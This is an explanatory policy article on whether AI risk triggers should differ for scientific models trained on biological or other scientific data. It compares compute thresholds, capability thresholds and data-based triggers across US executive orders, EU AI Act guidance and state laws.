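# Should Risk Triggers for Scientific AI Models Depend on the Type of Training Data?

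## What risk triggers are and what scientific models learn from

A risk trigger is a condition that, when an AI model meets it, requires the model's developer to act, for example by reporting the model to a government, testing it for danger or restricting who may use it. Lawmakers and companies wrote most of today's triggers with language models in mind, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But scientists also train large models on protein sequences, genomes, molecules, crystals and weather records. Whether those models should have their own triggers is an open question in AI policy. The answer depends partly on how each type of trigger works and partly on what each type of model learns.

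An October 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set different reporting thresholds for AI models depending on their training data. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. A developer who used 10^24 operations would therefore have had to report a genomic model but not a chatbot.

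### Compute, capability and data

Both of those lines are compute thresholds, triggers that depend on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single sum or product of two numbers. FLOP figures here give the total for a training run, not the speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of continuous work. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

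The European Union's AI Act uses the same number. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model, which it defines as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of its training cost. Most of these thresholds are set in AI companies' own safety policies. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports that the biological thresholds had converged on roughly the same test by May 2025. The test is whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy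 a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. This extra help is usually called uplift. A model that meets the threshold gets further risk assessment, stronger safeguards, or both.

Companies have applied safeguards before anyone could show that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, records that OpenAI first activated its "High capability" safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would find the relevant capabilities. The wording of a threshold can also make it hard to apply. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the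 company's admission that, at face value, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" meet it. Anthropic seems to think the phrase poorly describes the risk it has in mind. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a FLOP count is, but two careful people can disagree about whether a model has reached it.

The last kind, the data-based trigger, depends on whether particular hazardous data went into training, however small the model. It could require testing or managed access, in which users get different levels of access according to the model's risk and their own legitimacy. It could also apply to the data before any training begins. A developer ought to know what is in a training set, so the condition is in principle easy to check early. Deciding which data count as hazardous is harder, because someone has to judge what a model would learn from them. In a related practice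 called data exclusion, some developers already voluntarily leave selected biological data out of training so that the model does not learn a dangerous skill. The *International AI Safety Report* lists data exclusion among current safeguards and warns that many of these safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

### Why regulators count compute

The case for counting FLOP is that training compute correlates indirectly with risk. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to give a lower loss (the model's average prediction error), a lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

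Training compute is a convenient trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties such as guarding the model against theft can begin during training, whereas tests of what the finished model can do have to wait until training ends. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares small teams. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, 10^25 about $7 million, and 10^23 about $70,000, which a university laboratory might well be able to afford.

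The usual estimate for a transformer, the design behind most language models and many biological ones, needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small units into which developers cut the training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the 6 comes from. When a model reads one token and makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

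Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That total is six times the old US threshold for biological models and less than a hundredth of the threshold for all other models. The example is close to a real 2023 protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Epoch AI describes as having these dimensions and about this total. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had roughly the same total.

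The formula is simple but works well. Erben and colleagues used it to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply that method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At half of a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

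Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, models of quite different sizes can have similar compute totals. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million parameters needed more compute than one with 3.8 billion (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP against 7.5 × 10^22) because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens. The formula also has no term for what a token represents, so tokens of every kind count equally. In a chatbot's training data, a token is a word or part of one; in a protein model it is usually a single amino acid, and in a genomic model it is often a single letter of DNA.

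The count also leaves out compute used after training. Developers increasingly make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how governments might regulate that stage, found that every existing compute regime attaches duties only to training. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models worth a closer look. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards those models need. They were unsure whether even the first filter makes sense for biology.

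### What each family of models learns from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text and code, much of it from the internet. They then refine it with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. The model produces text and code, and it can also operate other software if connected to it. The training text includes scientific papers and textbooks, so people have already written down much of what the model can tell a user about biology.

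A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, so methods built for text are easy to apply to proteins. Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, most of them inferred from DNA and many from organisms in soil or seawater that nobody has studied individually. There are far fewer measured three-dimensional structures, about 213,000 in the main archive. Some protein models predict the shape into which a sequence will fold, or how a mutation will affect it. Others propose new sequences to fit a specification, which a laboratory must then test.

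Genomic models are trained directly on DNA or RNA sequences. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes across all domains of life, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Such a model can estimate whether a change in a gene is likely to matter and generate long new stretches of DNA that resemble natural ones. Some related models are also trained on measurements from single cells, and *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes using them to predict how a cell will respond when researchers alter its genes.

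Chemistry models train on molecules, which developers represent as strings of symbols or as networks of atoms and bonds, usually together with measured properties or records of reactions. The models predict properties such as solubility, forecast what a reaction will yield, or suggest new molecules with the properties a user wants. In drug discovery, they help chemists decide which candidates to make.

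Materials models work mostly with crystals. Their training data pair arrangements of atoms with energies and forces, which researchers typically compute from quantum mechanics because measuring them would take too long. A trained model estimates whether a new arrangement would be stable and how it would behave. Some models also generate new arrangements, for instance as candidate battery materials.

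Weather models learn from decades of atmospheric records, in which forecasters have combined observations and physical simulation into a regular grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. The models use the current state of the grid to predict its state a few hours later, and repeat this step to forecast days ahead.

A scientific foundation model is a model trained on a large body of scientific data that researchers can adapt to many tasks within the science. Definitions differ on whether such a model also counts as "general-purpose". The *International AI Safety Report* includes models that predict the structures of diverse biomolecules, because scientists can adapt them to many jobs. The European Commission looks for the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, because in its view "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities" as language does. (A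 modality is a type of data that a model takes in or produces.) Its guidelines give the example of a weather model that falls outside the rules even though it took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the compute that would normally suggest a general-purpose model.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The families differ in the kind of harm they might make possible as well as in their data. Much of the later debate rests on a distinction that Sandbrink (2023) drew in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Language models can explain, summarise and troubleshoot, so they may bring existing capabilities within reach of more people. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents, may instead increase the worst harm that a skilled group could cause. Sandbrink feared that the two together could give many people the ability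 to cause this greater harm, though he called most of these risks speculative at the time.

Halstead made a similar distinction in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Halstead considered novices unlikely to get far with biological tools, which required both scientific knowledge and programming skill, but thought some of the tools might help people with both advance the scientific frontier.

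The distinction matters for the choice of trigger. The threshold AI companies agree on most covers help to people with little training, so it measures access. A protein model that only an expert can run could fall well below that threshold and still raise the ceiling on the harm experts could cause. Several companies also have a second, higher threshold for helping experts develop novel threats, but the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the first.

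It is less clear how long the two effects will stay separate. Sandbrink expected that language models might one day become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools might come to need less skill. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports that coding agents can now successfully use biological software when given plain instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* treats it as unsettled whether AI mainly strengthens experts or enables novices.

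There are four competing positions on risk triggers. One is that biological models need a lower compute threshold than language models, because they may become dangerous at a much smaller scale. Another is that every model should face the same capability threshold, regardless of its training data. A third is that triggers should depend on whether a developer trained the model on particular hazardous data, not on its size. The fourth is that specialised scientific models should be exempt from rules written for general-purpose AI.

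## How laws have treated scientific models

Lawmakers have treated scientific models in opposite ways. For just under fifteen months, the United States set the compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other models. The European Union's test for a general-purpose model excludes most scientific models, however much compute was used to train them. In later laws and bills, US lawmakers have mostly dropped the special treatment of biology without arguing against it. A protein model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, is a good test case because some of these rules would cover it and others would not.

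### The US threshold for biology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", and to decide which technical conditions would bring a model under that duty. Until Commerce decided, an interim definition applied, which the Federal Register printed in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It had two limbs:

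- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained with more than 10^23 such operations "using primarily biological sequence data"

The order did not define "primarily", which leaves a loophole for models trained on a mix of biological data and text. It also gave no reason for choosing 10^23.

The duties were the same under both thresholds. A developer had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected the training run from attack. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws, and what it had done about them. The government's standards body, NIST, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already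 run for certain dangers, including that the model might make it easier for non-state actors to develop or obtain biological weapons. The reporting duty did not restrict the release of any model.

The biological threshold fitted poorly with the rest of the order. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on "broad data", is applicable across a wide range of contexts, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A biological model could cross 10^23 operations without meeting that definition. By the usual formula, training a model with 5 billion parameters, well short of "tens of billions", on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 10^23 operations. Whether a collection of protein sequences counts as broad data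 is also debatable. A developer would have been unwise to rely on this mismatch, because the interim definition applied to "any model" above the threshold. Still, the mismatch suggests that the drafters added biology to a framework they had built for language models.

The order's other compute rules show the same thing. Owners of large computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days and 10^23 in about seventeen minutes. Training a biological model past the lower threshold does not require such a cluster. By Heim and Koessler's figure for the Nvidia A100, ten of those chips could do it in about a year. The government would therefore have learned little about biological training from the cluster reports and would have depended on developers to come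 forward. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold for those rules was 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biology.

The order set its threshold before the studies that might have justified it, and elsewhere it treated the risks of biological models as an open question. It commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including risks from generative models trained on biological data, and on the security implications of training such models on biological datasets that the government hosts or funds. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of model might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to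 recommend how to oversee them.

### What became of the biological limb

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule covering "any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations. The regulatory text omits the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, but Commerce did not abandon it. The explanation published with the text in the Federal Register (2024) says those models "will be addressed in a separate survey".

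The proposal would have required developers to notify the Commerce Department every quarter of any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to reply. A developer with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The notice gives no reason for handling biology separately. Cost may have been a factor. Commerce certified that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations, because crossing the thresholds takes "vast computing power" that they rarely have. It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Commerce would have found it much harder to certify the same for a biological threshold that cost about $70,000 to cross at Heim and Koessler's 2024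 prices. The proposed definition of a company expressly included academic institutions, so a biological threshold could have required quarterly reports from university laboratories.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, interprets the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation of AI in general. The biological threshold ended because the whole order was revoked, not because the administration had rejected that threshold in particular. It was also in place too briefly to show whether reporting at 10^23 would have given the government useful information.

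### The European test

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. A scientific model therefore has to count as general-purpose before either set applies. The Act's definition also requires "significant generality", which is hard to check. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler indicator in two parts. A model is probably general-purpose if

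- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

The compute figure of 10^23 FLOP matches the old US threshold for biology, but the Commission derived it differently. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and training a model of about that size typically takes 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft had a different figure and cited several smaller models as reference examples. The Commission dropped those examples because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained the models purely for research, and it did not consider them representative of the models the Act should cover.

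The output condition excludes scientific models, and the Commission chose it because it regards language as the most versatile modality. The protein model in the test case is six times over the compute figure, but it produces amino-acid sequences. A protein sequence can't be used to communicate or reason in the way the Commission has in mind, even though the model writes it as a string of letters. The guidelines count computer code as text but don't mention biological sequences.

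The indicator is not conclusive. A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' example is a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, which generates text and exceeds the compute threshold but can only transcribe. Conversely, a model that fails the indicator is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

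In the guidelines' example of a model for weather or other physical systems, the model meets the compute criterion at 10^24 FLOP but not the output criterion, so the indicator suggests that it falls outside the rules. The Commission then checks this result against the definition, which confirms it if the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. A developer who adapted one large atmospheric model to a dozen different jobs could therefore not rely on the example without arguing that those jobs still amount to a narrow set of tasks.

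None of the guidelines' nine out-of-scope examples is a biological model. A protein model that predicts shapes, scores mutations and proposes new sequences might be doing three distinct tasks or three versions of one task, and the guidelines do not specify how to count them. The *International AI Safety Report* would count some models of this sort as general-purpose. The Commission's approach probably would not, at least while the second exception is reserved for exceptional cases. A provider whose model is not general-purpose has none of the duties attached to general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data.

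Scientists who start from somebody else's language model can also do substantial further training without taking on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A laboratory that further trains a 3 × 10^24 FLOP language model on biological data could therefore use up to 10^24 FLOP, more than the protein model in the test case took to train, without becoming a provider. The threshold depends only on the amount of further training, whatever the data. It is meant to spare ordinary developers paperwork, and it probably does, but a data-based trigger would treat the same laboratory very differently.

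All of this is the Commission's interpretation. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

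### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it sets no separate threshold for biology. A model trained only on protein data would not trigger this presumption even at 10^26 FLOP unless it also qualified as general-purpose.

A second route to the same status does mention biology. The Commission may, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results, the tools the model can use, and how many businesses and people use it. Point (d), in the text reproduced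 by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds the kinds of data the model takes in and produces, giving "biological sequences" as an example, and the level of capability that counts as state of the art "for each modality".

This is the closest EU law comes to the old US approach. The phrase "for each modality" seems to imply that what counts as a high-impact capability will differ between, say, text models and models that handle DNA. Designation requires no minimum compute, so a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP could qualify.

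The wording in point (d) is still far from a lower threshold for biology. Biological sequences are one example within one of seven criteria, and handling them triggers nothing automatically. The Commission has to make a decision about a particular model, and the provider's extra duties start only when it learns of that decision. Most importantly, the annex's criteria serve to assess "a general-purpose AI model", and the Commission's own guidelines tend to leave out the models most clearly built around biological sequences. The wording is thus most likely to matter for a model that handles both language and sequences, or for a biological model versatile enough to count as general-purpose without language.

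Equivalence to "the most advanced models" is also hard to apply to a specialist model. A leading protein model will look narrow compared with the best chatbots, but it might qualify almost by definition if compared with the best models in the same modality, as point (d) may imply. The guidelines state that the standard changes as capabilities advance, but do not settle which comparison to make. They mention modality in one other place, where a provider over 10^25 FLOP arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities should include the model's input and output modalities in the evidence. The provider may not argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to escape the classification.

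The Commission can adjust the compute threshold and add benchmarks through secondary legislation. This seems to let it set a lower threshold for general-purpose models that handle biological data, but the pressure so far has been to update the threshold for language models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, an internal Commission note had made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and given less priority to work on systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would move the automatic presumption even further from the scale of today's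 scientific models.

Neither the Act's first major amendment nor later guidance appears to have changed the position. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 30, describes the 10^23 figure as current. It also covers the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published that month. The changes the update lists mostly concern deadlines, high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, and none affects how a model is classified as a systemic risk.

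### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the revoked order's higher compute threshold but left out the lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Developers of frontier models must publish certain information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

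A specialised scientific model would have trouble meeting either part of that definition. The protein model in the test case used less than a hundredth of the necessary compute. Even if someone trained a biological model with 10^26 operations, its developer could argue that a model whose only output is protein or DNA sequences is not "designed for generality of output". The state could reply that a genomic model trained on every domain of life has broad data and many uses. This question will not arise until biological models are much larger. SB 53 counts expert-level help with biological weapons, the hazard that worried the drafters of the 2023 order, among the catastrophic risks that developers must address. But the statute applies only to models at a scale typical of language models.

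The definition in New York's RAISE Act was originally broader in one respect, because it did not require a model to be general. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some models distilled from one (trained to imitate its outputs). A genomic or weather model would therefore have been covered if it exceeded both thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost only about $70 million, so a model could have exceeded the first threshold but not the second. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including that law's emphasis on general foundation models. It takes effect in January 2027.

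### The federal framework and Congress

The current federal framework addresses a different danger, hacking, and its trigger is a capability threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The government assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether to designate it a "covered frontier model", according to Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). The assessment relies on classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order also rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licensing scheme, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

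That criterion would exclude a protein or genomic model, however serious its biological risk, because the model has no cyber capabilities to measure. It might cover a language model that could operate biological software, but only because of the model's hacking skills. The final framework may go further than the order. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) note in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that agencies had until August 1 to design it. But in mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not made the framework public and that it was unclear which models it covered. Developers of scientific models who were deciding whether to volunteer therefore could not check whether it applied to them.

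Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of "advanced" AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and does not mention the type of data. Unlike SB 53, it has no generality condition, so it would cover a scientific model trained with that much compute. The test-case protein model would fall far below the threshold.

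A separate bipartisan draft, released in June 2026, would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress passed a similar bill that applied to frontier models, the federal definition of a covered model would matter more than California's or New York's.

The protein model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have been reportable in the United States in 2024. Today it meets none of the compute triggers in the table below except the first half of the EU's general-purpose test.

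| Rule | Trigger | Treatment of modality | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general limb | More than 10^26 operations | Any type of data | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological limb | More than 10^23 operations | Only models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule | More than 10^26 operations | Biological models left to a separate survey | Proposed September 2024, never finalised |
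| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP and a listed type of output, with exceptions both ways | Output must include language, or images or video from text | Non-binding, but the basis for enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | No separate figures, but general-purpose models only | In force |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Commission decision on an individual model | Biological sequences named as a factor, but general-purpose models only | In force |
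| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Broad training data and generality of output required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | No generality condition as first passed; amended to follow California more closely | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |
| US voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | No biological criterion announced | Voluntary; text unpublished as of mid-October 2026 |
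| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Any type of data | Bill before Congress |

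## The case for a lower trigger for biological models

A protein model trains only on protein data, while a chatbot trains on text about many subjects. Supporters of a lower compute threshold argue that a biological model may therefore gain a serious biological capability with far less compute than a general model would need. A single threshold high enough to exclude ordinary language models would also exclude that biological model. A lower threshold for biological models would give the government early notice of it, and the burden on developers would be modest if they only had to report the model and could still train and release it.

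### Why less compute might be enough

To illustrate the first step, suppose that 0.1% of a general model's training tokens are biological sequences. If its training uses 10^26 operations, about 10^23 of them process those sequences. A model trained only on biological sequences gets the same amount of biological training with 10^23 operations. On that assumption, the two thresholds in the 2023 US order were equally strict about biology. If the share were 1%, the matching threshold for a biological model would be 10^24.

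The order's drafters did not publish a calculation like this, and it leaves a lot out. A general model also learns biology from textbooks and papers, and training on one kind of data may help with another. Still, a total that counts every token equally understates how much biology a specialised model has been trained on.

Some evidence suggests that specialised training improves performance at this scale. xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, beat smaller protein models on most benchmark tasks, according to Epoch AI. Those benchmarks measure usefulness to biologists, not danger. Even some leading advocates of regulation accepted that biological models might not yet be able to contribute substantially to a new pandemic pathogen. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) made this concession in *AI and biosecurity*, a proposal in *Science* led by researchers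 at Johns Hopkins University. They wanted rules in place anyway because they expected the necessary data to become cheaper and more plentiful.

The second step, that a single high threshold would miss these models, is easier to establish. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since about September 2024 and found training compute of between 10^17 and 10^24 operations among the small subset with estimates. The largest training runs devoted to biology used about a hundredth as much compute as those for leading language models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore miss every specialised biological model whose compute is known.

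### What early notice would achieve

Early notice matters because many developers in this field publish their model weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take, so a compute threshold can alert officials while there is still time to ask questions or arrange a test. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* counted the order's reporting duty among the existing parts of an early warning system.

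Some experts thought any regulation was premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that making biological weapons is "very complex" and that governments should understand the models' capabilities better before regulating them. This is a good argument against restricting releases but a weaker one against reporting, which is one way for a government to gain that understanding.

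But a developer that had run no safety tests could have reported little about its model's dangers. The government would have learned that a large biological model existed, how much compute it took and how well its developer protected it. That information would have helped officials decide where to look next, but they would still have had to investigate the risks themselves.

The burden would have been small at first, since Halstead counted only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations in 2024. A US rule would also have reached most of the field's largest projects. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58% of 59 publications on biological models had at least one author working in the US, as did 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute. However, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had the most compute in Epoch AI's early 2024 dataset, came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech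 company, so a US reporting duty might have given officials no notice of it.

### Who has argued for it

The 2023 order set a lower trigger for biological models but did not explain why. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, took the order's biosecurity provisions as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety. The order also commissioned studies of which models were most dangerous, so its drafters may have wanted to receive reports while the government was still working that out.

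In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked the research organisation RAND to explain its role in drafting the order. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order as a whole, and his letter gives no reason for the choice of 10^23.

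The fullest public argument came from the Johns Hopkins group. In August 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that regulators start with models trained with very large amounts of compute on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely available. Both kinds would face an independent evaluation before release, and a federal agency could impose safety measures if the results warranted them. This proposal goes well beyond the order's reporting requirement.

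On compute, however, the *Science* proposal was far less strict than the order. Its example of "very large" was 10^26 operations, which was the order's general threshold, not its biological one. No known biological model was close to that, so only the second class could have covered any model at the time. Anita Cicero, a co-author, told TIME that the group did not want to cripple the industry or slow progress.

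The group soon moved closer to the order's position. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (December 2024), a submission to the US government's AI Safety Institute, recommended extra scrutiny for any biological model trained with more than 10^23 operations, on the grounds that models with the most compute would generally be the most capable. Separately, it recommended scrutiny for any model that its developer claimed had a dangerous capability, and for any model trained on highly sensitive data. The center warned that compute alone was not enough, because the models with the greatest potential for harm might be small.

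Since then, members of the group have concentrated on data, and by 2026 the group's main proposal for biological models was about what goes into training. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026), who include Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins and a researcher at RAND Europe, argue that a model's capabilities are closely tied to the type of data it learns from. Pannu told Axios that the concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The group still supports government review of powerful models, which Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins centre, called for again in September 2026 (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026).

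The US government has meanwhile focused on later stages of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two recent policies. A July policy restricts high-risk life sciences research but does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. A November policy sets standards for synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. It places duties on those makers and their customers, but not necessarily on model developers. Neither policy would give officials early notice of a large biological model.

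### How few developers act unprompted

A reporting duty would be less necessary if developers already managed these risks themselves. In a 2024 community statement on AI and protein design, researchers promised to develop safety evaluations and run them before releasing models. TIME counted 175 signatories that August. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promises but thought them insufficient, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard method for assessing risk. They pointed out that society does not rely on voluntary promises alone when scientists handle live Ebola virus.

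The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and this is the most widely quoted evidence that voluntary action falls short. The figure probably comes from a database that Epoch AI expanded in 2025. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, says that the database covers more than 360 models and that "fewer than 3%" of them had safeguards.

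They defined safeguards broadly, counting training-data filtering, refusal of certain requests, access controls and even evaluations of the model's risks, which do not by themselves protect anyone. The sample also favoured recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, whose developers should be the most likely to take precautions. Both choices should have raised the figure, which makes 3% look very low.

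However, Halstead considered that most biological tools pose limited risks, and a developer whose model can do nothing dangerous has no reason to add safeguards. The figure therefore does not show that 97% of developers were careless. To measure carelessness, a survey would have to count safeguards only among models that need them.

Epoch AI's newer survey suggests that little has changed. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of its 1,196 models, but more than half of the models with safeguards were leading language models, included because they are relevant to biology. Among the rest, the share was 1.4%, or sixteen or seventeen models. Only 2.3% of all models had a reported risk-related evaluation, and about two-thirds of those were also language models, which leaves about nine specialised ones. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the newer one counted evaluations separately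 from safeguards. It may also have missed some safeguards, because Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers and checked by hand every entry with a reported safeguard but not every entry without one.

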